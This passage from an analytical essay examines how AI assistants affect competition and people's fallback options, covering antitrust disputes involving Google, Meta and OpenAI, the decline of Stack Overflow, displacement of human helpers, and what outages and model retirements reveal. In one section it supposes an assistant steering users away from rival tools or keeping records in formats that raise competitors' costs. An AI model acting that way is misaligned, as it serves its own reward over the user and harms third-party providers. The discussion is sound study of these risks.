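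The remedies that would help rivals reach scale have moved slowly. Google must share some search data with approved competitors, who may use it in AI products as well as search engines. *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Google had not yet had to provide any, because nobody had settled the licence terms or the privacy safeguards. At the end of October, Judge Mehta expressed concern about the delay (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In mid-November, the committee that oversees the remedies told him that Google could share its search results with AI companies while blocking their use for "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on retrieved documents (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Such a block could make the results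 much less useful to a competing assistant.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the inclusion of AI products and argues that Mehta was wrong to reject a ban on payments for defaults. The appeal court had not yet scheduled oral argument by then.

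### Chatbots in WhatsApp

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, lets businesses connect their own systems to the app to exchange messages with customers. AI companies used this connection to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*, these included ChatGPT and Perplexity, as well as smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a policy that barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from January 2026 and left only its own, Meta AI.

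The Italian competition authority acted first. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, opened an investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it might intervene before the investigation ended. In March, Meta let the other assistants back in for a fee. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the Commission considered the fee to have the same effect as the ban and extended its case to cover Italy in April.

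On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. Its announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), gives the Commission's reasons but not Meta's reason for the policy. The order lasts until the Commission decides the full case, which has no legal deadline. The Commission's findings that Meta holds a dominant position and has abused it are provisional.

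The dispute shows how a company can move from refusing rivals access to raising their costs. A fee that covers the cost of carrying a chatbot's messages is not suspicious, but a fee no competitor could afford would have the same effect as a ban while looking like ordinary pricing. To tell them apart, the Commission would need to compare the fee with what the traffic costs Meta and what an assistant can earn from it.

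The Commission hurried because, it argued, small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for assistants, and a final decision might come too late to help them. ChatGPT can reach people through its own app. A newer assistant that relies on WhatsApp to find users could go out of business if it lost access for two years, as the bookkeeping firm did after losing 400 customers, and winning the case afterwards wouldn't bring it back.

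### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that offers developers a choice of AI models, including OpenAI's. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February, agreed to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding assistant to compete with those of Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and with OpenAI's Codex. The deal would therefore put one of OpenAI's customers under a competitor's ownership.

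On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It added that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI offered the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply Cursor with future models.

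IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision commercially, arguing that the withdrawal strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. This explanation and OpenAI's stated reason may both be true, and either could have led to the same notice. OpenAI's stated reason would become more credible if it continued to supply other coding tools that compete with Codex but have kept to its terms.

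OpenAI's decision is also a weaker case of foreclosure than Meta's. IDC notes that developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor if they pay for access through their own accounts. SpaceX said in June that it was training a model with Cursor. The withdrawal makes Cursor less convenient for people who prefer OpenAI's models, but Cursor can continue without those models.

### What an assistant itself can do

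None of these cases is evidence that a trained assistant would try to shut out a competitor. Google, Meta and OpenAI are companies with revenue at stake, and people at each of them decided what to license, charge or withdraw. Ana's assistant can't license an app store, pay a phone maker, set the price of access to WhatsApp, cut off a competitor's supply of models or buy another company.

The assistant does have some influence through the work Ana gives it. The table shows four ways an assistant could affect competing providers, and how the effect changes when many users have the same assistant.

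| What the assistant controls | Effect when one user has it | Effect when many users have it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Ana never tries a competing tool | The tool attracts too few new customers |
| Choices she leaves to it | Her payments go through one service | Other payment services lose business |
| Accounts it may cancel | She loses a subscription and can renew it | The provider may close |
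| The format of her records | Her accountant has to convert them | Accountants must all pay for conversion or turn clients away |

The last row describes a way of raising rivals' costs. An assistant could do this without planning to, by keeping records in whatever form is easiest for it to read.

The assistant's motives would also differ from a company's, although the Chicago argument has a close parallel in Ana's shop. A monopolist that already collects the full value of its main product gains nothing by taking over a competitive market for another product. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for Ana's options gains nothing by replacing a tool that duplicates its own work. Both arguments fail when there is more to gain. The till company stood to gain from the 600 customers who didn't need its software. The assistant could gain if replacing the tool freed subscription money for Ana to spend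 on something new, or if its reward counted only what the assistant adds.

### One policy, many copies

An assistant that works only for Ana can't put the bookkeeping firm out of business, because losing her subscription only reduces the firm's monthly profit from $3,000 to $2,990. But a company may run the same model for millions of people, and a model that advises Ana to cancel will probably advise other shopkeepers in her position to do the same.

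Suppose half of the firm's 1,000 customers use this assistant. It tells each of them, truthfully, that it can do their bookkeeping and save them $10 a month. If 80% of them cancel, the firm loses 400 customers and closes. No copy of the assistant intended this or needed to communicate with another copy, and each may have given its user good advice.

This is plausible only for an assistant used by a large share of the provider's customers. The provider survives unless more than 30% of its customers leave, so if only a quarter used the assistant, the provider would survive even if all of those users cancelled. Several smaller assistants could together have the same effect if they gave similar advice, and they might well do so, since different models can share a strong bias towards established brands.

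Assistants could also close the firm through recommendations alone, without cancelling anything, though this would take longer. Suppose the firm normally gains 50 customers a month and loses 5% of its existing ones, which keeps it at 1,000. If assistants steer 40% of the new customers elsewhere, only 30 arrive each month and the total gradually falls towards 600. It drops below 700 after a little over two years.

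Human advisers can have a similar effect when they all follow the same fashion, but their opinions usually differ. If a thousand shopkeepers consult a few hundred accountants, some accountants will recommend the tool and others will advise against it, so their advice will largely balance out. When one model advises all the shopkeepers, a slight preference in the model pushes them all in the same direction.

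This also weakens the safeguard of adding Ana's fallback power to the reward. While the firm is open, Ana can renew her subscription at any time, so cancelling hardly changes her fallback. Even a copy that correctly predicted 399 other cancellations would have no reason to advise her differently, because the firm would close whether or not she kept paying. The reward would reflect the loss only after the firm closed, and no single copy could have prevented the closure.

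To prevent this, the developer would have to evaluate the advice as a policy, by comparing what happens when every copy gives it with what happens when none does. Researchers could make that comparison in a simulated town of 1,000 shops, each with its own assistant, and a few dozen providers with realistic fixed costs. They would run the simulation once with copies of one model and once with a mixture of models, and count the providers still open after two simulated years. If many more closed in the town with one model, that would be evidence that uniform advice is dangerous in itself. If about the same number closed in both towns, the cause would more likely be that the assistants were replacing the providers' work, and variety among assistants would do little to protect the providers.

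## Replacing human helpers and communities

The help people give one another depends on somebody asking for it, just as a bookkeeping firm needs enough paying customers to stay open. Ana's neighbour reads her supplier's letters for free and has no wages or servers to pay for, but he can still stop being available if she stops asking.

Ana has good reasons to ask the assistant first. It answers in seconds at any hour, an extra question costs her nothing, and she needn't worry about looking foolish. Computing students interviewed for *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) said they were reluctant to burden classmates with frequent requests and could ask ChatGPT instead. They still placed a high value on human help and on belonging to a community, so people can ask their helpers less often without valuing them less.

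If Ana asks her neighbour for help less often, she can still fall back on him as long as he stays available. But if nobody asks him, he may lose touch with the people he used to help or find something else to do with his evenings. Help then becomes harder to find for everyone who relied on him, including people who have never used an assistant.

### How a forum can empty

Suppose shopkeepers share an online forum where volunteers answer questions about tax, leases and suppliers. It has 70 volunteers, who each visit about once a week, and one in ten of them can answer any given question. About seven people who know the answer therefore visit each week, so the average wait for an answer is one day. With 35 volunteers the average wait is two days, and with seven volunteers it is ten.

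Now an assistant starts answering some of the questions. Volunteers have fewer questions to answer and fewer people to impress, so some of them leave. Replies then take longer, and more shopkeepers turn to the assistant because they don't want to wait.

How far this goes depends on how strongly each step drives the next. Suppose a 1% fall in questions leads to a 0.8% fall in volunteers, and a 1% fall in volunteers leads, through longer waits, to a 0.5% fall in questions. Each 1% fall in questions then causes a further fall of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. Call this fraction g. If the assistant takes 10% of the questions at the start, the share that remains once the forum settles is

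0.9^(1/(1 − g)).

With g = 0.4, the forum ends up about 16% smaller, so the loop adds 6 percentage points to the original loss. With g = 0.9, it ends up 65% smaller. If g is 1 or more, the forum keeps shrinking without limit.

However, with fewer questions competing for the volunteers' attention, the remaining ones may get quicker or better answers. That would lower g, perhaps by enough to make the loop unimportant.

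### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to hurt. Two were programming sites, in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time.

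They compared the change in activity on Stack Overflow with the change on those sites after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Over the first six months, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than the comparison implied, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. They regard 25% as a lower bound because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions. They did not extend the comparison beyond mid-2023 because by then capable models were available in both countries and had improved at mathematics.

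Posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to about 60,000 by 2022, then dropped by another 20,000 in half a year. Programmers weren't randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, so the faster decline could be a coincidence, but the comparison with other sites makes that less likely.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives more recent figures from the site's public database.

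| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Monthly question counts vary with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,442 for July 2026, while Cornelißen's later query returned 1,175. Neither count includes deleted questions.

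AI can't explain the whole decline, because the number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. Poleg writes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 also disrupted the question counts, so the later fall can't be attributed to AI alone. Still, the site received 1.3 million questions in 2022, after years of complaints about unfriendliness, and only about 109,000 in 2025. People may have tolerated the unfriendliness until they had somewhere else to ask.

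As with the shopkeepers who left Ana's accountant, programmers choosing the quicker answer would be enough to produce these figures.

The company that runs Stack Overflow rejects predictions of the site's death. Its senior vice president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), said they "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". The archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers survives, and it remains an alternative for anyone with an old problem, but it is much less useful for software that came out last month. Cornelißen points out that a public answer also helped whoever had the same problem two years later, whereas an assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history.

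### Which questions and answerers went

Assistants may have taken over the basic questions and left people the harder ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

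But the total number of questions was falling sharply. Applying these shares to the whole site's monthly counts gives about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025. The estimate is rough, because the shares come from one programming language, but it suggests that the number of hard questions fell by more than 80%. Programmers may have posted fewer of them because the models had learned to answer them. They may also have posted fewer because the experts had left, as the feedback loop would predict.

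Some evidence suggests that experts did answer less. In the comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, questions fell by about 10% and all posts by 15%, so answers fell more than questions, though the estimate for questions is imprecise. Answers also fell more than questions among people who had posted more than ten times. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a smaller audience makes answering less rewarding.

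*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) grouped users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. In the year after its release, people who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer but answered more, and their answers became more similar to those GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of these answers than before. AI therefore brought in some new helpers, but they were a poor substitute for the old ones. The study compares users only with their own earlier trends, not with an unaffected site, so it can't rule out other causes, such as the strike.

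Researchers disagree about whether newer or more experienced users left first. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by 8%, while posts by people who had posted between one and 100 times fell by about 22%. The two groups measured experience differently and used different comparisons. The answer matters because a forum that loses its newcomers also loses the people who would have become its experts.

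There is no comparable evidence for the last part of the loop, in which replies slow down and people stop asking as a result. Researchers could look for topics where a prolific volunteer left for an unrelated reason, such as a new job, and check whether waits grew and questions fell over the following months. If questions held steady, g would be small, and the collapse would mostly be due to individual programmers preferring an assistant. The forum could then shrink and still serve the people who wanted to use it.

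Communities that offer more than information may lose less activity to AI assistants. Burtch and colleagues estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million daily visitors, or 12% of its traffic, after ChatGPT's release, but found no decline in posts to Reddit communities on the same programming topics. They attribute the difference to stronger social bonds among Reddit's users. However, their data end in March 2023, less than four months after the release. Kim and colleagues also cite other research in which expert users became less active in some Reddit communities with many loyal members.

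### Classmates and colleagues

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Muthusekaran and Man (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities. Students often responded to a classmate's question by telling them to ask an AI tool. Forum data can't show what happens in such cases, where the helper is still there but declines to help. Some students felt isolated and less motivated as the support around them broke down.

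A student who avoids AI would get the same reply from those classmates, so non-users also lose a source of help. But seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, or how much students helped one another before.

Anthropic (2025) looked for similar changes among its own staff, surveying 132 engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Staff now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues. One employee asked Claude 80–90% of their questions. Another disliked how often colleagues now responded to questions by asking whether they had tried Claude, much as the students did with one another.

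The 80–90% figure is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show how much less that person asks colleagues. The same employee reported asking far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50 in total, taking 80% of them to Claude still leaves ten for colleagues. If the total had only doubled to 20, colleagues would get four. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need to count the questions employees ask each other.

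About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team had not changed. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The interviewees work for the company that makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. The interviews date from August 2025, when the models were much weaker than today's, so the pattern may have changed in either direction.

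AI assistants do some work that no person would otherwise have done. Anthropic's employees estimated that 27% of what they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If a shopkeeper has no Portuguese-speaking neighbour to read her letters, an assistant that reads them replaces no helper. Assuming that a person would otherwise have answered every request therefore overstates displacement, most of all for people who had little help to begin with.

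### Company and loneliness

Companionship is part of the help people get from personal support. Personal support is also easier to study by experiment, because researchers can decide who talks to a chatbot. They did not do this in any of the studies of forums, students or colleagues.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. On most days they also felt less lonely than a control group. The chatbot doesn't account for the whole drop over the week, because loneliness fell in the control group too, probably from taking part in the study itself. The analysis includes only people who completed all seven days, which may leave out some whom the chatbot didn't help.

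This is good evidence of short-term relief, and it counts against the view that chatbots simply make people lonelier. It is weak evidence about displacement, because someone could feel better every evening while seeing their friends less often.

Longer trials address the question more directly, but some of their findings are still correlational. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomized study of 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Its outcomes include loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Random assignment can establish the effects of whatever the researchers assigned, but not the effects of heavy use when participants choose how much to talk. If the heaviest users end up loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to it more.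 The second explanation is plausible, since the paper notes that some people turn to chatbots to cope with loneliness or to replace social support.

Comparing chatbot users with people who don't use one would be more informative about human ties. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) set up this comparison by assigning people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play games without AI. It hypothesized that people who most want company will see the chatbot as more human, and that the chatbot will then have more influence on how they get on with other people. If so, an average over all participants could hide a large effect on a few of them.

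Even this design would need one more step to measure fallback power. At the end of the study, the researchers could withdraw the chatbot for a week, ask participants to get help with a real problem, and record whom they contacted and who responded. Loneliness scores can't replace this record, because a person may not feel lonely and still have nobody to call.

### Why a neighbour is harder to restore than a spreadsheet

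Human helpers can be harder to replace than tools. If Ana deletes her spreadsheet, she can restore a copy in minutes. But her neighbour is willing to help her because they have done each other small favours for years, and if he moves away, the next neighbour won't have that history with her.

Suppose that each month there is a 50% chance that Ana needs a favour from him, such as taking in a parcel, and a 50% chance that he needs one from her. Each favour takes the giver 20 minutes and saves the receiver an hour. On average, Ana saves 30 minutes a month and spends 10 minutes helping him, so she gains 20 minutes, and so does he.

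Then the assistant starts to read her letters, and the chance that she needs him in a given month falls to 10%. She now receives 6 minutes' worth of help a month on average and still gives 10. Counting only this help, the friendship leaves her 4 minutes a month worse off, and it became a net loss for her when her chance of needing him dropped below one in six. If she lets the friendship lapse, she saves 4 minutes a month and he loses 28, although he has never used an assistant.

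Few people keep track of favours this closely, and many would take in a neighbour's parcel for nothing. But the example shows how an assistant can weaken a relationship by replacing a small part of it. The assistant took over only the letters, but help with those letters was what Ana got in return for taking in her neighbour's parcels. Regular requests for help also keep people informed about each other. After two years without a conversation, Ana may hesitate to knock, and she may not know that he has been ill or has found a job with long hours.

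A forum is even harder to restore, because many people have to come back at about the same time. A software company can reopen a closed service by paying staff to run it, but forum volunteers come for the questions and the audience, which return only if the volunteers do. If one volunteer rejoins the seven who remain on the shopkeepers' forum, the average wait for an answer falls from ten days to just under nine, which won't bring back anyone who can get an answer from an AI assistant in seconds.

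An assistant could help keep such ties alive by referring users to people for some requests. Ana would again gain more than she gave if it suggested the neighbour often enough for her to ask him only once every five months. She might ignore the suggestion, though, as some users in Sharma and colleagues' study did. A referral also takes some of Ana's time on the day, so training an assistant on her immediate approval would do little to encourage referrals.

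### When replacement harms someone who chose it

Ana may not want to go back to asking her neighbour for help, perhaps because he talks too long or she dislikes owing favours. If she understands what she is giving up and the loss is only hers, it is hard to say that the assistant has harmed her. An assistant that kept sending her back to him for her own good would treat her like a child.

She never decided to lose touch with her neighbour, so her choice is weaker evidence that she is better off. She made it in small steps, as with the notes that tied her to her assistant, and no single letter was worth a walk next door.

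The students have a further problem, because what each one gets depends on what the others do. Suppose every student saves ten minutes a week by sending classmates to an AI tool, but would gladly give up those ten minutes to belong to a group that helps its members. If only one student goes back to helping classmates, that student loses the ten minutes and still has no group. So they can all act sensibly and still end up with an arrangement none of them wanted. Telling individual students to rely less on AI would do little to change this, but a course that set shared projects might do more.

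People can also misjudge what they will gain or lose by turning to an assistant. In the week-long experiment on loneliness, participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help them. Such mistakes can keep people from using an assistant that would help them, or lead them to give up people they will miss.

When Ana's neighbour loses his help with parcels because of her choice, her consent doesn't cover his loss, even if she has every right to make the choice. If the assistant had told her without good reason that he misread her letters, it would be partly responsible for her decision to drop him. An outsider couldn't tell whether this had happened just from seeing that she had stopped asking him, and would need to read her conversations with the assistant from before she stopped.

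Once a year, an assistant could show Ana which people she used to ask for help and no longer does. She could then decide whether to call any of them while they still remember her.

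## Backups that decay and what outages reveal

Ana may lose touch with her neighbour, and her spreadsheet goes out of date if she stops entering figures. Every backup takes time or money to maintain, even if no company attacks it and the assistant never discourages her from using it. Whether she keeps maintaining her backups depends largely on how often the assistant fails.

### What a backup is worth

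A backup is worth keeping when the chance of a failure, multiplied by the loss the backup would prevent, exceeds the cost of upkeep. The calculation for a full year uses the expected number of days with a failure instead of the chance of one.

Suppose Ana keeps four backups, each for a different part of her work, and again values her time at $20 an hour. The spreadsheet takes her half an hour a month, and a paper file of supplier orders takes 15 minutes. A second account with another assistant costs $20 a month, and a telephone line for orders costs $15.

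| Backup | Upkeep per year | Loss prevented per bad day | Bad days per year to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | $120 | $40 | 3 |
| Second account | $240 | $60 | 4 |
| Paper file | $60 | $10 | 6 |
| Telephone line | $180 | $15 | 12 |

In the first year the assistant is down for 15 days, and all four backups pay for themselves. In the second year it is down for five days, so Ana gives up the telephone line and the paper file. In the third year it is down for only two days, and she drops the other two backups. Those two days cost her $250, but she saves $600 in upkeep and ends the year $350 better off. Her backups lose value because the assistant rarely fails, which is also why they added so few bits to a reliable assistant.

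Each decision is sensible if the future resembles the past three years, which contained only short outages. But suppose Ana also has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing the assistant for good, perhaps because the company shuts down or bans her account. If having no backups would then cost her $8,000 more than having all four, this risk adds $400 a year to the value of the backups, which is more than the $350 she gained by dropping them. She probably wouldn't learn of this risk from her own experience, because she would have an 86% chance of getting through three years without such a loss.

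Real assistants don't all become more reliable year after year. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* uses data from Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. ChatGPT's median daily number of reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, while Claude went from almost no reports in early 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. These counts depend on how many people use a service as well as how often it fails, so some of Claude's increase reflects its growth. Still, ChatGPT's users have probably had less reason over time to keep a backup, while Claude's may have had more.

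### When backups fail together

The table assumes that Ana's second account works whenever her main assistant doesn't. If each service is down on 2% of days for unrelated reasons, both are down on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of days, or about one day in seven years. But if half of each service's down days come from faults at a cloud provider they both use, both are down on about 1% of days, or nearly four days a year, which is 25 times as often.

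A backup prevents a loss only on days when it works. If the second account also fails on half of the five bad days in Ana's second year, it saves her $150 and costs her $240. She should drop it and keep the spreadsheet, which is on her own laptop. If she doesn't know that the two accounts share a provider, she will keep paying for the second one, and she might even drop the spreadsheet first because the account seems to make it unnecessary.

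Customers often can't see what a service runs on. Two bookkeeping apps with different names may use the same model, and two different models may rely on the same network. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*).

Services that share a supplier don't always fail together, though. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) notes that when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. A fault in that technology could have stopped both. To choose a good backup, Ana therefore has to consider what might make her assistant unavailable, as well as which company built it.

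A shared failure can also overwhelm a backup that could cope with one customer. If only Ana loses her assistant, her accountant can probably fit her in. But suppose 200 shopkeepers, each with good reason to count him as a backup, lose the same assistant the day before a tax deadline. If he has time for only ten of them, he can't help the other 190.

### When a backup exists but is no use

Three years after Ana last updated her spreadsheet, the file may still be on her laptop, but it doesn't work because its prices are wrong. Even with current prices, she might be unable to use it when she needs it. She may have forgotten the password, the employee who understood the formulas may have left, or the calculation might take her four hours when she has only one. She may also have lost her bookkeeping skills, but regaining them wouldn't recover a forgotten password.

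Ana's fallback power is what she could achieve now, so a backup adds to it only if she can use it. Checking that a file exists is much easier than finding out whether she could run the shop with it. Storing the file costs almost nothing, so she may stop maintaining it without deciding to give it up.

Frequent failures help keep a backup usable. If the assistant has 15 bad days a year, Ana opens the spreadsheet every three or four weeks and notices when a price is wrong. If it has two, she opens the spreadsheet about twice a year. As the assistant becomes more reliable, the backup becomes less valuable and she gets less practice using it.

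People can also be hard to use as backups, even when they are willing to help. Oh and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without language models. Participants felt they would burden other people by asking for help. One feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others things that are easy to look up. Two of those who did ask found people more helpful than a chatbot.

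Oh and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users who depended on these tools. Their study had no comparison group and didn't measure output. Participants reported putting off or abandoning tasks, settling for rougher writing and finding web searches tiring. One worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to make up for the slower pace. Another planned to start her postponed tasks after the study, which she could do only because the withdrawal was short.

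One participant said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. METR (2026), which measures the capabilities of AI models, also reported a significant increase in developers who declined to join its research on programmers' productivity because they didn't want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put off some people. Studies that rely on volunteers therefore probably miss many of the people who would lose most without AI. Outages and bans avoid this problem because they affect people who never agreed to give it up.

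### A few hours without a chatbot

Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares individual investors' trading during ChatGPT outages with their trading in similar periods when it was working. During outages, trading volume was 5.6% lower and the number of trades was down 6.3%. Singapore Management University describes a related study in which trading fell markedly only about 30 minutes after an outage began. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders.

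The 5.6% average includes investors who never use ChatGPT, so the drop among its users was probably larger. The fall in trading doesn't show whether those users opened another chatbot, made the same trade that evening or gave up the idea.

Claims about outages at work are often much more dramatic. After Claude failed on 24 February 2026, a startup founder said that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The figure was an impression rather than a measurement. Online discussions are also weak evidence. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a preprint about a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, found both emotional and practical reliance in Reddit posts, but people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to post.

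### Italy's ban and the Fable 5 suspension

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, with users in Austria and France. It reported that Italian users with a listed employer or other organisation published new versions of their software about half as often over the first two working days of the ban, and then recovered. Their total activity didn't change significantly.

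Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper in 2024 with a larger study of over 36,000 users, adding Spain to the comparison. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it and found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. Users did, however, resolve fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their changes. Before the ban, these programmers may have lost time to ChatGPT's wrong answers, which were common in its early months, or it may have distracted them.

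*Beyond Code* (2025) tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal week by week before, during and after the ban, and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, a less surprising result than the 2024 paper's. It covered a longer period, used different comparison countries and measured output differently, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2024 paper. Neither paper supports a loss anywhere near 50%.

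Italians also had substitutes from the start. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped within days of the ban. Claude and Google's Bard, both launched a few weeks earlier, were still accessible. The results on output can't separate people who got round the ban from those who turned to a competitor or worked unaided. ChatGPT was only four months old, so programmers had had little time to fall out of practice with their older methods. The same ban today could cause a much larger loss.

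In a more recent withdrawal, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend one model, Claude Fable 5, for all customers on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. The suspension lasted 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

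The Fable 5 users switched within a day. While the model was available, 82% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, named it. During the suspension fewer than 1% did, and about 75% named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged into a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These developers opened 5.0 pull requests per day during the suspension, slightly more than the 4.8 they opened before the model's release.

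That measure could easily miss a loss of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who proposed the change also merged it 95% of the time, so the result mainly shows that developers still considered their work finished. After the suspension, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. The developers may not have missed it much, but the figure could also be low because Anthropic restored access gradually across platforms, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

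Three days is hardly long enough for anyone to come to depend on a particular model. The developers' quick recovery is still evidence that they could manage without Fable 5, but most of them replaced it with another Anthropic model. If they had moved to OpenAI's Codex just as quickly, that would have been evidence against dependence on Anthropic but not against dependence on AI, because they would still have had an assistant to write their code.

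### After GPT-4o

Users can wait out an outage, so the harm is mostly the inconvenience of waiting. When an assistant shuts down permanently, they have to find another way to do the work or give it up, and they learn which alternatives remain.

GPT-4o's retirement was permanent, but it removed only one model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI removed it and launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

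*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o in August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. Few described moving to another service.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a smaller OpenAI model to classify a much larger set of posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was equivalent.

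Neither study had a comparison group, and neither measured how much work people lost or how soon they found a substitute. Someone who switched to GPT-5 without difficulty had little reason to post under a hashtag for saving GPT-4o, so the posts can't show what share of users had no alternative.

A replacement that works for one person may not work for another. Someone who used GPT-4o to write spreadsheet formulas could get formulas from GPT-5. But one user in Lai's study had a companion called Rui, who the user believed could not exist without GPT-4o, so even a more capable model would not provide the conversations with Rui that the user wanted. Lai argues that such users protested because moving their companion elsewhere made no sense to them.

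Wu notes that OpenAI still offered developers a fixed November 2024 version of GPT-4o outside ChatGPT. This backup worked, but people who had only used the app would have had to learn to use a developer service to reach it. It also lacked the later updates they were used to.

None of these events tested whether people would go back to accountants, neighbours or their own spreadsheets if all assistants disappeared. The retirement couldn't test this because GPT-5 was already available in the same app.

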